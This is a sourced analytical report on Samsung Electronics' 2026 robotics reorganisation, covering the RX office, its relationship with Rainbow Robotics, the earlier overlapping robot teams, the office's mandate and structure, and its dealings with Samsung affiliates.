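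The RX office made Samsung's relationship with Rainbow less clear. In *분산된 로봇 역량 결집…삼성전자, 로봇 기반 AI 자율공장 전환 가속*, published in the trade paper ETNews on the day Samsung announced the office, Lee (2026) predicted that Rainbow would keep supplying its cobots and humanoids and that Samsung would probably run its own robot business through the office. Lee also expected Samsung to try to sell robots to companies around the world. In *삼성전자, 5년 공들인 로봇사업 본격화···통합 컨트롤타워 띄웠다(종합)*, published the same day, Ko (2026) instead described Samsung's commercial plans as based on Rainbow.

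Some investors took the news as a sign that Samsung and Rainbow were separating. Lee Sang-soo, an analyst at iM Securities, disagreed, arguing that Samsung wanted to bring together humanoid teams scattered around the company and that it was too early to conclude it meant to bypass Rainbow and build a humanoid alone. Jin (2026), who reported his comments in *레인보우로보틱스, 삼성전기 기술임원 영입…AI 로봇 솔루션 개발 '고삐'*, also saw no sign of a split, citing rising sales between the two companies and another Samsung-trained executive at Rainbow.

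By November the division of work was clearer. Rainbow was concentrating on wheeled industrial robots and sold only a simple two-fingered gripper, though customers could add another company's hand. A second industry source told Jin that Samsung appeared to have taken over the "future-oriented" work on two-legged walking and hands since Rainbow became its subsidiary. This is an outsider's view, and neither company has announced such an arrangement, but it fits what each is doing. Samsung's prototype reportedly has five-fingered hands, and Rainbow is not developing a hand, according to the same source.

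Samsung's two-legged humanoid could still compete with Rainbow Robotics' RB-Y2, a wheeled robot with two arms, because both would suit many of the same factory jobs. The RB-Y2 is due in the same year that Samsung plans to show its humanoid at CES. If Samsung sells to outside companies, as ETNews expects, a customer could end up choosing between the two.

Rainbow also has partners outside the Samsung group. Two days after Samsung announced the RX office, ZDNet Korea reported that Rainbow was pursuing joint development of an industrial humanoid with another Korean firm, Tomorrow Robotics. This suggests that Rainbow doesn't expect Samsung to supply everything it needs.

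### Orders, staff and designs

Sales are the best documented link between the two companies. Rainbow's sales to Samsung were 2.4 billion won in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 billion a year earlier, according to Park's *삼성·LG 제조 자동화 속도…계열 로봇사 성장세* (2026). They made up 27% of Rainbow's revenue. In the second quarter, they rose to about 3.3 billion won, Jin reported, but remained about 27% of revenue because the rest of Rainbow's business grew at the same pace.

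Samsung is therefore an important customer, but Rainbow does not depend on it. Robostar, a robot maker whose largest shareholder is LG Electronics, got 44% of its first-quarter revenue from LG. Park links the growth in both cases to the big companies automating their factories. He does not list which robots Samsung bought or where it put them, so the sales figures alone do not show that Samsung has found the RB-Y1 useful on a production line.

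There is also good evidence of people moving from Samsung to Rainbow. Jin identified three executives with Samsung backgrounds:

- Jang Se-myung, a non-executive director since March 2024, is still an executive vice president in Samsung Electronics' planning team.
- Kim Yong-wan, the chief financial officer, joined in March 2025 from a Samsung Electronics support centre in Suwon.
- Cho Han-sang joined in May 2026 from Samsung Electro-Mechanics to lead part of the AI laboratory. He had worked there on using cameras and AI to find defective products.

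Two of the three appointees hold positions that let a shareholder oversee money and strategy. Only Cho's appointment has an obvious technical purpose, and even he came from an affiliate rather than Samsung Electronics' robot teams. Oh moved in the other direction, bringing knowledge of HUBO to Samsung's Future Robotics Office.

It is unclear whether the coming humanoid uses Rainbow's designs. Samsung said in 2024 that it would combine its AI and software with Rainbow's robot technology, and two years of work under HUBO's creator probably influenced the robot. That influence could have come through an actuator, a walking controller or experience of which parts fail first. But the industry expects Samsung to present the robot as its own development, and Rainbow can't have supplied the hands if it does not make any. Samsung is also testing touch-sensitive electronic skin for its robot hands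 with a different company, the Korean start-up Midas H&T. Most likely, the body draws on some of Rainbow's know-how and the hands on little or none, but no published parts list, patent or licence confirms this.

### What it means for Rainbow's other shareholders

Other investors own 65% of Rainbow, and their interests differ from Samsung's. If a humanoid business earned 100 billion won a year, Samsung's share would be about 35 billion under Rainbow and the full 100 billion under the RX office. Samsung therefore has a financial reason to develop the most promising robots itself, and enough votes to influence what Rainbow does instead.

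Prices are another possible source of conflict. When Samsung buys a robot from Rainbow, each won off the price saves Samsung a won but reduces the value of its stake by only about a third of a won. Samsung gains in the same way if Rainbow's engineers or technology move to it for less than they are worth. It would also benefit from a low share price if it ever wanted to buy the remaining shares.

Korean company law offers some protection. Two-thirds of a company's directors must approve a deal with a major shareholder in advance, and the terms must be fair. Since July 2025, directors have also owed a duty to shareholders as well as to the company, which could put Jang in a difficult position because he sits on Rainbow's board while working in Samsung's planning team. But these rules are better suited to a sale at an unfair price than to a product Rainbow never develops, and neither clearly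 obliges Samsung to build its humanoid through Rainbow.

Rainbow's other shareholders have arguably done well out of the arrangement. The company has a large customer it might not otherwise have won, and it may be able to use Samsung's overseas sales network. Wheeled robots may also be the better business for the next few years, in which case Samsung has taken on the expensive and uncertain part of the work. Anyone who held Rainbow shares from the end of 2024 to late November 2026 has roughly tripled their money. The risk is greater for someone who buys at 500,000 won expecting Rainbow to make Samsung's humanoid.

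The companies' public comments do not directly address the conflict. When Samsung raised its stake, an official told Asia Economy that the deal would contribute to "win-win" growth. In July 2026, shortly before Samsung announced the RX office, a Rainbow official told Jin that the company wanted to become a "full-stack" robot maker and could do so because it had its own core humanoid technology. That ambition is hard to reconcile with leaving legs and hands to Samsung, unless the arrangement is temporary.

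### Smaller stakes and the search for acquisitions

Samsung's other known robot investments are much smaller. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that Samsung was putting $10 million into Skild AI, an American company that trains a single model to control many kinds of robot. The funding round valued Skild at about $4.5 billion, so Samsung's stake would have been roughly 0.2%. In February 2024, Bloomberg reported that Samsung's investment group had committed $5 million to Figure AI, a Californian humanoid maker valued at about $2.6 billion, which was also about 0.2%.

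Stakes of this size give Samsung no control, but they can provide an early look at a company's progress and a friendly contact if Samsung later wants to buy software or negotiate a larger deal. They also make sense as a hedge, because if Skild's approach works, a robot maker might do better to license such a model than to train its own.

Samsung has bought several companies since it took control of Rainbow, but none of the recent deals listed by Park of inews24 was for a robot maker. In 2025 it acquired FläktGroup, a German ventilation and cooling company, for 1.5 billion euros, along with the US digital health company Xealth and the audio business Sound United. Its subsidiary Harman also agreed to buy the driver-assistance business of ZF, a German car parts maker. Harman wanted that business for cars, though its cameras, sensors and software for interpreting a machine's surroundings have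 something in common with robotics.

Samsung can afford to buy more of Rainbow. At late November's share price, another 15% of the company would bring Samsung's stake to half and cost about 1.5 trillion won, less than 2% of Samsung's operating profit for the third quarter of 2026. A bigger problem may be that robot companies have become very expensive relative to their sales, and that their value lies largely in engineers who can leave.

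Samsung seems to be looking for further acquisitions. In November 2026 it promoted Mathieu Apotheker, who leads corporate development in the DX Division, to executive vice president. Park reported that the company credited him with leading negotiations with partners in AI and robotics. Ko had raised the possibility of further acquisitions when Samsung announced the RX office in July, but there was no confirmed target or price.

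## Separate robot teams and pressure to merge them, 2025 to July 2026

In mid-2025 Samsung Electronics had four groups working on robots inside its DX Division, and Rainbow Robotics outside it. Each had a sensible reason to exist, but their work overlapped, and Samsung merged most of it a year later.

### Four groups in one division

| Group | Started | Robot work | Reported to |
|---|---|---|---|
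| Future Robotics Office | 31 December 2024 | Humanoids and other future robots | Chief executive |
| Robot Center, Samsung Research | By 2024 | Mainly robot software | Head of Samsung Research |
| Robot developers in Global Technology Research | Unclear | Robots for Samsung's production lines | Production-technology institute, within DX |
| InnoX Lab | 4 August 2025 | Factory automation and core humanoid technology, among other projects | DX Division |

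The Future Robotics Office, led by Rainbow co-founder Oh Jun-ho, began with little more than a brief. Samsung's statement, reproduced in Rainbow Robotics' *Samsung Electronics To Become Largest Shareholder in Rainbow Robotics* (2025), said the office would develop "future robots including humanoid robots". In February 2025, Oh told reporters that "nothing has been concretized yet", according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Hubo Dad' Oh Junho, Samsung Team Leader*. He also recalled that Samsung had researched humanoids from 2008 and later stopped.

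Samsung said the office reported directly to "the CEO", but it is unclear who that was throughout 2025. Roh Tae-moon took over the DX Division in April and became a chief executive only in November. ETNews later listed the office as part of DX, so in practice it may have answered to whoever ran the division.

The InnoX Lab was the first new unit Roh set up there. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics DX Establishes 'InnoX Lab' Dedicated to Company-wide AI* describes four initial tasks. The lab would spread the use of digital twins (computer models of a factory or machine that let engineers test changes before making them), apply AI to logistics, automate manufacturing with "physical AI" (AI that controls machines) and develop core technologies for humanoids. It would draw people from across the division for each project.

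A day later, on Tuesday, Samsung invited its own staff to apply for humanoid jobs at the Future Robotics Office. The jobs covered walking and whole-body control, manipulation, mechanical design and middleware, the software that connects a robot's hardware to its control programs. In *Samsung Electronics Gathers Top Humanoid Experts in Future Robot Task Force*, the Asia Business Daily said it expected the office to work more closely with Samsung's AI teams. But much of this work overlapped with the development of core humanoid technology that Samsung had assigned to another unit on Monday.

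Samsung Research had its own robot engineers, including those it received when Samsung broke up the robot business team in 2024. By July 2026 they had developed a way for a robot to assemble and insert cables, according to Humanoid Guide's *Samsung reorganizes robotics teams for humanoid robots*, which summarises a Korea JoongAng Daily article. Cables are harder to handle than rigid parts because they bend. A robot can work out where a screw's tip is from how it is holding the screw, but a cable's plug can swing several centimetres while the gripper stays still, so the robot has to keep finding it again.

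The robot developers in Global Technology Research, an institute that works on production technology, had the closest ties to manufacturing. ETNews describes their purpose as building up Samsung's manufacturing capability.

### What the split allowed, and why it was slow

ETNews saw an advantage in this arrangement because Samsung could work on many kinds of robot at once. The company holds 10,347 robot-related patents, in areas ranging from autonomous driving to wearable devices, but only 46 deal directly with humanoids, according to *Samsung Electronics Accelerates Humanoid Robot Push With AI Factories*, MENA Startup Digest's summary of a report by the Korean newspaper Chosun. Separate teams also let production engineers deal with current problems while Oh's office worked on machines that might take several years. If one group chose a poor approach, the others did not have to follow it.

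According to ETNews, having separate teams made it hard for Samsung to act quickly in a fast-changing market. ETNews did not name a project that the split had delayed, but it could delay, for example, a robot that plugs a cable into a circuit board. The cable software would come from Samsung Research, the hand from a Hand Lab inside the Future Robotics Office, and knowledge of the production line from Global Technology Research. If the hand's designers moved a finger joint, the software team might need new training data and the production engineers might need a new fixture to hold the board. Each team has its own boss and deadlines. When they disagree, the first person with authority over all of them is the head of the DX Division, and until November 2026 Roh was also running the phone business.

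Samsung gave a similar reason for merging the teams. Verdict reported that the company expected the new structure to reduce barriers between them and speed up decisions and deployment, in effect conceding that the barriers existed. *SamsungElectronics Finally Bets Big on Robots* (Park, 2026) reports that Kim Hye-bin, an analyst at IBK Investment & Securities, also thought the merger would raise expectations of faster decisions. The diagnosis is plausible and several people share it, but nobody has estimated how much time Samsung lost.

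### No robots at CES 2026

Samsung had no robot to show at CES in Las Vegas in January 2026, but its rivals did. Hyundai Motor Group unveiled a new electric version of Atlas, the humanoid made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, and announced a partnership with Google DeepMind on physical AI. LG Electronics showed CLOiD, a home robot with two arms. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, mentioned both companies' robots in his address. The theme of Samsung's own event was "Companion to AI Living" (Samsung, 2026), and its new products included a 130-inch television.

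On 5 January, Korean reporters asked Roh why Samsung was missing from the robot boom. The Asia Business Daily's *Why No Samsung Robots?* (2026) quotes him calling robotics "an extremely important future growth engine". He said Samsung was steadily preparing to sell robots to businesses and consumers, but its first priority was automating its own plants. Samsung would use its robots there once they reached a certain level, and would "make them public at that point". Roh also said the company was considering more investments in robot firms, and named robotics, air conditioning, car electronics and medical technology as its four priority areas for investment and acquisitions.

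This was a reasonable answer from a company that plans to be its own first customer. It also gave no date, which was probably wise after Ballie. But Roh had said the first public showing would depend on the robots being good enough for factory work. If Samsung presents a humanoid at CES 2027 that is not yet good enough for that work, it will arguably have dropped his condition within a year.

Park, who covered the show for inews24, later pointed out that both Korean rivals already ran robotics directly under a top executive: Vice Chairman Chang Jae-hoon at Hyundai and chief executive Lyu Jae-cheol at LG Electronics. The contrast with Samsung was smaller than this suggests. LG (2025) announced Lyu's appointment only in late November 2025, and LG Electronics (2026) described 2026 as the starting point of its robotics push, with a new Robotics Business Center. Samsung had announced a robotics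 office reporting to its chief executive a year earlier, but that office covered only part of its robot work. Hyundai's advantage was Boston Dynamics, which gave it a humanoid to show on stage.

### A review and a recruitment drive

Park's unnamed industry sources said Samsung responded to CES by reviewing how competitive its robot business was, and that this review led to the RX office. According to Humanoid Guide's summary of the JoongAng article, Samsung's management diagnosis team, which audits how well its businesses are run, examined the robot organisations before the planned merger. The company-wide Business Support Office handles such audits, so some of the pressure probably came from outside the DX Division. Neither account includes a date or findings, and they may describe different reviews.

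For the next few months, Samsung kept building up the organisation it had. Oh was still head of the Future Robotics Office in late February, according to IFR's *Dr. Junho Oh elected as new President of KAR* (2026). Samsung opened another round of internal applications for the office at the end of April and closed it on 8 May. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Ramps Up Robotics Talent Recruitment* reported that Samsung also held a briefing to explain the office's work to employees. Samsung may have held the briefing partly to avoid the reluctance that the old robot business team had met in 2022.

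The recruitment followed Samsung's first-quarter earnings call, in which the chief financial officer, Park Soonchul, set out the plan the new staff would work on. He said Samsung was learning to make key robot parts itself and would develop manufacturing robots before adapting the technology for homes and shops. Humanoid Guide adds that Samsung described this as one of two tracks, alongside partnerships, and would consider acquisitions when needed.

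Transferring engineers to robot teams is faster than hiring outsiders, but it leaves gaps in their old teams. The same job posting also sought staff for "AX", Samsung's name for its effort to reorganise the company around AI. It is unclear how many people moved. Park reported that in July Samsung was still asking employees who had worked on robot batteries and wireless charging to join the RX office. Open applications may not have produced enough people with those skills.

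In May, the Asia Business Daily called the Future Robotics Office the "control tower" of Samsung's robotics. Two months later, Korean reporters were using the same phrase for the RX office. The older office seems to have had little control over the other teams, despite the label.

### The "HX" report

A few days before Samsung announced the RX office, the Korea JoongAng Daily reported that the company was preparing to merge its robot teams, possibly under the name "HX", for "Humanoid Experience". Chen (2026), in *Samsung consolidates robot teams and weighs standalone HX division*, repeated the story on 21 July but relied on JoongAng and its industry sources, so the article does not independently confirm it. Korean media, including Park (2026) in *삼성전자, 노태문 대표 직속 'RX사업추진실' 신설…로봇 사업 속도*, had already reported Samsung's announcement by then.

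| | JoongAng report | Samsung's announcement, 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| Name | HX, one option under consideration | RX (Robotics eXperience) |
| Teams | Future Robotics Office, Samsung Research's robot unit, Global Technology Research | Robot capabilities from across the company |
| Status | A dedicated organisation that might later become a full division | An office directly under the chief executive |
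| Head | A replacement for Oh | Roh |
| Senior recruits | Several executives from global technology companies | Lee Dong-kun, formerly of Hyundai, and two professors |

JoongAng's report proved largely accurate. It got the name wrong, but had presented it only as a possibility. "Robotics" is also a broader word than "humanoid", and can cover arms and wheeled machines. The report had described a standalone division as a future step, which Samsung was considering for when the organisation had its own production line and was making a profit. In July 2026 there was no sign of either, so Samsung's choice of an office rather than a division fits that account.

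The list of teams is harder to check. In August, Shin (2026) reported in *Samsung Launches Dedicated ‘Physical AI’ Team* that an AI lab in the RX office had succeeded a group in the "former" Future Robotics Office, so RX had clearly absorbed at least part of that unit. The merger presumably involved only the robot developers at Global Technology Research, since the institute also does other production work. Neither the JoongAng summary nor the reports of the announcement mention the InnoX Lab, and it is unclear what became of its humanoid project.

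JoongAng's sources correctly described the merger and Oh's replacement before Samsung did. Their account of the management review therefore deserves some trust, though Samsung has not confirmed it.

### How much CES 2026 had to do with it

The claim that CES 2026 caused the reorganisation comes mainly from Park's article of 22 July, which attributes it to people in the industry. The order of events fits that claim. Samsung looked bad beside Hyundai and LG, Roh had to explain the absence to reporters, and a review and a merger followed. Samsung also created the office outside its usual year-end reshuffle, as The Investor noted, so it evidently did not want to wait another four months.

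Samsung's interest in humanoids predates CES. The company had set up the Future Robotics Office a year before the show and was moving staff into humanoid work by August 2025. At that time, an industry official told The Asia Business Daily that Samsung's robot business had been "close to a hardware-focused technology demonstration" and would now concentrate on commercial humanoids. The plan to make parts in-house also followed an earlier argument by Oh, who said in February 2025 that anyone developing a humanoid must know how to make actuators.

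Before CES, Samsung tended to add robot teams, and the InnoX Lab made the overlap between them worse. The first reports of a plan to combine the teams came after the show, which gives some support to Park's account. But Samsung announced the merger more than six months after Roh's press conference, and for part of that time it was recruiting for an office it was about to replace.

Financial pressure is another explanation, and it fits the July date better. The Investor linked the urgency to trouble in Samsung's consumer businesses. Analysts estimated that the phone business might have made its first quarterly loss between April and June 2026 because memory chips had become expensive, while cheaper Chinese rivals were taking sales from its televisions and appliances. Financial News' *The Next Frontier Is Robots* (2026) instead cited Samsung's belief that the race to mass-produce humanoids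 was speeding up in the United States and China. CES would have made that race more visible, so the two explanations are compatible.

Roh said at a phone launch in London in July that the office's purpose was to turn Samsung's earlier robot development and investment into "full-scale commercialization", Shin reported. He did not mention CES, but this is only weak evidence against Park's account, because a chief executive would be unlikely to say in public that rivals had embarrassed the company.

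CES 2026 probably hastened the merger, but there is too little evidence to call it the cause. Park's claim that the show influenced Samsung's choice of CES 2027 for its robot debut is more plausible, because the company's absence had been so noticeable at CES. The date of the management review would help show whether CES 2026 caused the merger, since the show could not have prompted a review that began before January 2026.

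## What Samsung set up in July 2026: mandate and structure

Samsung Electronics announced the RX office on 21 July 2026 and tasked it with planning medium- and long-term robot strategy, developing core technology, and turning robots into a business. The Future Robotics Office had the narrower job of developing robots. Ko described the change as a shift in emphasis from acquiring technology to commercialising it.

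Samsung's announcement is vague about what the work involves. The company promises "differentiated robot experiences and new business opportunities", according to Lee (2026) in *Samsung Electronics launches CEO-led robotics unit to drive future growth* (The Korea Times). Samsung's earlier remarks to shareholders and investors give a better idea.

### What the mandate covers

Lee Dong-kun, who came from Hyundai Motor Group in May, is in charge of strategy and must draw up the robot roadmap. A useful roadmap would set out which factory jobs to automate first, which parts to make or buy, and when to start selling to other companies. Roh had already confirmed at the shareholders' meeting in March that factories would come first, followed by sales to other businesses and then to consumers, according to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics to Launch a Robot Organization Directly Under the CEO*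 (2026). The July announcement added no dates or sales targets.

Roh told the same meeting that Samsung would build its strength in areas such as AI-controlled robot hands. Hands are difficult to build, and The Investor cites Samsung as saying that a dexterous one can make up 17 to 31% of a humanoid's component cost. On a robot with 50 million won of parts, that would be 8.5 to 15.5 million won, so a cheaper hand would noticeably lower the robot's price.

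Samsung's chief financial officer told investors that, as well as developing its own technology, the company would invest in and work with Korean firms that make AI platforms for robots. Financial News expects Samsung to speed up acquisitions and investments in hand technology and robot foundation models. The office's technical work therefore includes judging other companies' technology, which its engineers can do better than a finance department.

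The business part is the least defined. Samsung has announced no product or price, and it will use the first robots in its own factories, where they would bring in no outside revenue. They could still save money by doing a job more cheaply or damaging fewer parts, so Samsung could reasonably call the first phase a commercial success without selling any robots. Outsiders would have trouble seeing those savings.

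Samsung had raised expectations before the office existed. On its January earnings call, it said it aimed for "tangible" results in its humanoid business during 2026, GDN Online reported. It reportedly showed its board a prototype in November, which is a tangible development result but hardly amounts to a business yet.

The office's most urgent task was preparing for CES, which its mandate doesn't mention. Park reported in July that the office had concentrated on the show from the day it started, and in late November that it was still doing so. A trade show gives the hardware and software teams a shared deadline, but preparing for it takes time away from the factory robot, because performing a few rehearsed tasks well for an audience requires different work from doing a single job all day in a factory.

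### From Roh down to the labs

Samsung Electronics has two CEOs, Roh and Jun Young-hyun. The RX office, which many English reports describe as reporting to "the CEO", is under Roh, who also heads it.

This gives the office unusual power within the DX Division. If it needs a battery engineer from the phone business, Roh can approve the move alone because he runs both units. He can't do the same with the chip business, which Jun runs. Financial News expects Samsung's chip plants to be among the sites that supply varied data for training robots, and the office would presumably need Jun's agreement to work there, though there is no sign that he objects. The office's authority over Samsung Electronics is therefore less complete than "directly under the CEO" suggests.

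Three units inside the office are known by name and head:

| Unit | Head | Known work |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics Strategy Team | Lee Dong-kun, executive vice president | The medium- and long-term roadmap |
| Robotics System Group | Hyung Seung-yong, vice president | Design and control of actuators for manufacturing robots and humanoids |
| Physical AI Lab | Koo Dong-han, vice president | Walking, whole-body control and reinforcement learning |

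The Physical AI Lab is probably part of the RX office, since Shin reported in August that the office includes an AI lab. Park's earlier report on the promotions of Hyung and Koo is ambiguous. It puts the office's name before Hyung's title but does not repeat it before Koo's, so the Korean sentence could mean that only Hyung works there. Kris Hauser also heads a robotics lab at the office, but it is unclear how that lab relates to the other units.

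Roughly, Hyung's group handles the robot's body and Koo's lab its movement. The two jobs can't be fully separated, because if Hyung's engineers change a gearbox, Koo's may have to retrain the walking controller.

It is also unclear how many layers of management separate these engineers from Roh. Samsung promoted both men to vice president, its lowest executive rank, on 24 November, so neither was an executive for the first four months. At Samsung a "team" is usually larger than a "group" or a "lab" and often contains several of them. Hyung and Koo may therefore report to a more senior head of development rather than to Roh. In its July announcement, Samsung named only Lee as the head of a unit. It also said that two professors would join, Kim Hyoun-jin for robot control and Kim Ui-kyum for hands, but not what they would run. Financial News reported that Samsung planned to add more executives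 for hardware, AI and software, which suggests that the structure was unfinished when Samsung announced it.

### What moved in and what stayed out

| Unit | Position after July 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Future Robotics Office | Inside | Reported on the day of the announcement |
| Robot engineers at Samsung Research | Inside, at least in part | Two newspapers name Samsung's research organisation as a source of staff or skills |
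| Robot developers at Global Technology Research | Probably inside | Named in a report before the announcement |
| Humanoid project of the InnoX Lab | Unclear | Absent from reports of the merger |
| Bot Fit staff | Unclear | Absent from reports of the merger |
| Rainbow Robotics | Outside | A separate listed company |
| Acquisition teams | Outside | Under other executives |

The Future Robotics Office is the only clear case of Samsung folding an existing unit into the RX office. ETNews reported the move, which came less than 19 months after the Future Robotics Office was created.

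It is less clear how much of Samsung Research moved into the new office. Ko names both it and the Future Robotics Office as sources of the new office's capabilities, while Financial News refers more loosely to "R&D organizations". Neither says that Samsung moved the whole Robot Center. Samsung Research still existed in November, when Samsung promoted an executive in its data services lab. That lab produces and processes training data for AI, which robots also need, so the RX office probably still has to ask another part of Samsung for help.

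The office contains most of the DX Division's research on humanoids and factory robots, but not all of Samsung's robotics. Although Rainbow counts as a subsidiary, it has its own board, staff and shareholders, so Samsung cannot absorb its engineers through an internal reorganisation. Samsung's robot vacuum cleaners also seem to have stayed in the appliance business, as none of the July reports mentions moving them.

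### Seoul, Gumi and three foreign countries

The office is based at the Seoul R&D Campus in Umyeon-dong, in the city's southern Seocho District. Samsung is moving its robot staff there and says it will keep investing in offices and laboratories. Sharing a building matters more for robots than for most software, because a team needs to be near its few prototypes and it helps to have a part's designer there when the part breaks.

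The data factory will be at Gumi, a smartphone production site in North Gyeongsang Province, about 200 kilometres from the Seoul campus. Lee of The Korea Times writes that it will collect and analyse data from real industrial settings and work closely with the Seoul researchers. LG Electronics, by contrast, is building its own robot data factory at its research campus in Yangjae-dong, close to Umyeon-dong, Park reported.

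LG's researchers can walk over to see why a recording is bad, but they have to recreate factory work in a city laboratory. Samsung's operators in Gumi will be next door to real phone production and the people who know how to do it, but the engineers who train the neural networks are a few hours away in Seoul. Gumi looks like the better choice for a company that wants robots on its own phone lines, provided the Seoul engineers go there.

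Samsung also announced research hubs in the United States, China and Japan. The reports disagree about whether these already exist:

| Source | Wording |
|---|---|
| Lee of The Korea Times | Samsung will expand its network "by establishing research hubs" |
| GDN Online | Samsung "plans to establish" hubs |
| Park, 21 July | Samsung will set up research bases |
| The Investor | "Further research bases are planned" |
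| Ko | Samsung will expand its global research bases |
| Financial News, morning article | Samsung "plans to maintain" hubs |
| Financial News, evening article | Samsung will use "its research centers" |

Most of the reports describe the centres as new. The clearest exceptions are in the English edition of Financial News, where "maintain" may be a poor translation. But Financial News could also be right that the centres already exist, because Samsung has had general research institutes in all three countries for years. Most likely, Samsung plans new robotics groups and may put some of them in buildings it already has. None of these reports gives an address, an opening date or a number of staff, so how much of the network is new remains unclear.

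Samsung said it wanted hubs in the United States, China and Japan to gain access to local specialists and technology. The United States is strong in AI models for robots, China in cheap hardware and fast production, and Japan in precision gears and motors. If American rules on sharing technology with China tighten, Samsung might have to keep some of its American hub's work out of the Chinese one.

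### Does the office coordinate the affiliates?

Financial News wrote that the office "is expected to serve as a control tower" for robot work at Samsung Electronics, Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Samsung Display and Samsung SDI, but did not say who expected this. Accounts of Samsung's own statement refer to capabilities "across the company", which most naturally means Samsung Electronics. On the day of the announcement, Park also called the office a "control tower", but for bringing together robot work from around the company. A day later, Park wrote of pooling robot capabilities at group level. The claim about the affiliates therefore has some support in the press but apparently none in Samsung's announcement.

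The office has good reasons to want their help. Samsung SDI, for example, has unveiled SolidStack, a prototype solid-state battery for humanoids. Solid-state batteries replace the liquid inside an ordinary lithium-ion cell with a solid material, which can make them safer and let them store more energy in the same space. That would suit a robot with limited room in its torso.

Financial News lists five affiliates whose sites could also supply robot data, including Samsung Heavy Industries, which builds ships, and Samsung E&A, which builds industrial plants. A robot trained only on phone assembly would learn little about carrying a cable through a half-built ship. The variety of sites is an advantage, but only if the companies agree to share their data.

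The office could have more authority over some companies than others. Samsung Electronics controls Samsung Display, so it can choose the directors and expect cooperation. It owns only about a fifth of Samsung SDI and just under a quarter of Samsung Electro-Mechanics, which are both listed companies with their own boards. Roh can't order either company to develop a part, lower a price or hand over recordings from a production line, because its directors have to act in the interests of their own company and its shareholders.

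Those interests can conflict with the RX office's. In February 2025 Samsung SDI agreed to develop robot batteries with Hyundai Motor and Kia, whose group also owns Boston Dynamics. A battery maker should want to supply every successful humanoid, while the RX office might not want Boston Dynamics' Atlas to get the best cells. Data could be just as sensitive, because a recording of a battery line may reveal how SDI makes cells for a carmaker, and the carmaker may have a say in who sees it.

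The office has other kinds of influence. It can place orders, which gives it some leverage with suppliers because it might one day need batteries for thousands of robots. It can also sign joint development contracts that specify who pays and who owns the results. Samsung also has an older channel for coordinating its electronics affiliates. The Business Support Office began as a task force at Samsung Electronics that took over much of this work after the group dissolved its central headquarters, the Future Strategy Office, in 2017. If two affiliates developed the same robot part, executives there would probably be better able to resolve the duplication than Roh's robot engineers.

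The office therefore seems more likely to decide what Samsung's humanoid needs, and leave the listed affiliates to compete or cooperate to supply it, than to give them instructions. The term "control tower" is misleading if it suggests otherwise. The office's decisions could still shape much of the affiliates' robot work, because a part designed for Samsung's robot might become the version they offer other customers.

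### Staff, money and accounts

Samsung has not published the office's headcount. The old robot business team had about 130 people in 2022, but the RX office draws on several later groups, so that figure is a poor guide to its size. In July, Samsung was still recruiting for the office internally and said it would keep hiring outside experts.

Samsung has not published a budget for the office either. The closest figure is the 2,655 trillion won investment plan it announced at the end of June. Financial News reports that the plan includes a mass-production line for humanoid robots, a lead factory for smartphones and a home-appliance innovation centre, but gives no separate amount for the robot line. The total is more than eight times the combined 2025 revenue of the DX and DS divisions, so it is no guide to what Samsung will spend on robots. The plan does show that Samsung was planning to mass-produce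 humanoids before it had set up the office or shown a humanoid in public.

Samsung can afford the office because of its chip business, which earned about 99% of the 107.44 trillion won third-quarter operating profit that Nam reported. If the office had 1,000 people who each cost 200 million won a year, the total of 200 billion won would equal about four hours of the company's operating profit at the third-quarter rate. Prototypes, computing and laboratories would add to that, but even several times as much would be small relative to the company's profit.

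Samsung's businesses other than chips, including Samsung Display, Harman and the DX Division, made about 0.94 trillion won in the quarter. Three months of the assumed staff cost, 50 billion won, would be about 5% of that. For the next few years, robotics is much more likely to add to the DX Division's costs than to offset weaker earnings from phones and appliances, which is the role *Samsung creates a CEO-led robotics division to chase humanoid robots* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes for it.

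Samsung has not said whether the office's spending counts against DX or is funded centrally. If it counts against DX, Roh has to defend it while his other businesses are under pressure to cut costs. If Samsung funds it centrally, chip profits can cover several years of losses. The costs probably fall on DX, because Roh runs both DX and the office, and in November Samsung described robotics as part of the DX head's job. A fall in memory prices could hurt the office under either arrangement, because the whole company would have less to spend on projects that don't yet earn anything.

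Separate accounts are unlikely to settle the question soon. Samsung did not create a new company that would have to file its own accounts, although Stanciuc describes the move as a decision to "spin out a standalone division". Under the reporting rules that apply to Samsung, a company generally has to report a business line separately once it accounts for a tenth of total revenue, profit or assets. A tenth of Samsung's 2025 revenue is more than 30 trillion won, so at an assumed price of 100 million won each, it would have to sell over 300,000 humanoids a year to reach the revenue threshold. Samsung could choose to publish robot results earlier, and might if they were good. Until then, Rainbow's accounts are the only detailed ones for any robot business that Samsung controls.

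### The reorganisation of December 2026

Samsung reorganised the DX Division again at the end of the year. It settled the changes and briefed employees on 26 November, and the new structure took effect on 1 December, according to Park (2026), in *삼성전자 DX의 체질전환…M&A로 성장, 프리미엄폰으로 수익*. None of the changes Park lists affects the RX office. Roh had remained its head when he gave up the phone business six days earlier.

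Of the new units, the Corporate Development team is probably the largest change for robotics. It will handle acquisitions and strategic investments for DX. Ban (2026), in *삼성전자 M&A 전담조직 신설… 성장동력·신사업 발굴 ‘속도전’*, also reported the creation of a dedicated acquisitions unit. Corporate Development reports to DX's head of management support rather than to the RX office, and the Business Support Office has had a company-wide acquisitions team since 2025. If Hyung's engineers wanted Samsung to buy a small maker of robot hands, they would probably have to persuade at least one of these teams first. This should protect Samsung from overpaying for a company because of an impressive demonstration, but it could also slow down the RX office, which Samsung created to move quickly.

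The phone business gained a Home AI team, which will work on using the phone as a hub to connect and control household devices. Samsung eventually wants robots in homes, and a home robot would have to work with that system. A new centre under DX will sell business customers packages of products and services for houses and buildings, and some of those customers might later want robots. Park does not connect either unit with robotics, and Samsung may not need to decide for some time who will sell its robots.

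Samsung also reduced the number of similar units and closed some labs inside its product businesses. Park does not name them. Any robot project still running in one of those labs in November may have ended or moved to Umyeon-dong.

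## Who runs the office

Roh Tae-moon heads the RX office. Financial News wrote on the day of the announcement that Roh "will lead the office", and The Investor reported the same. Two days later, Kwon of inews24 gave Roh's additional title as *chujinsiljang*, or head of the office. Roh kept that title in the November reshuffle, according to Park's *삼성전자, 전영현·박학규·노태문 유임…사장 승진 3명 모두 반도체* (2026).

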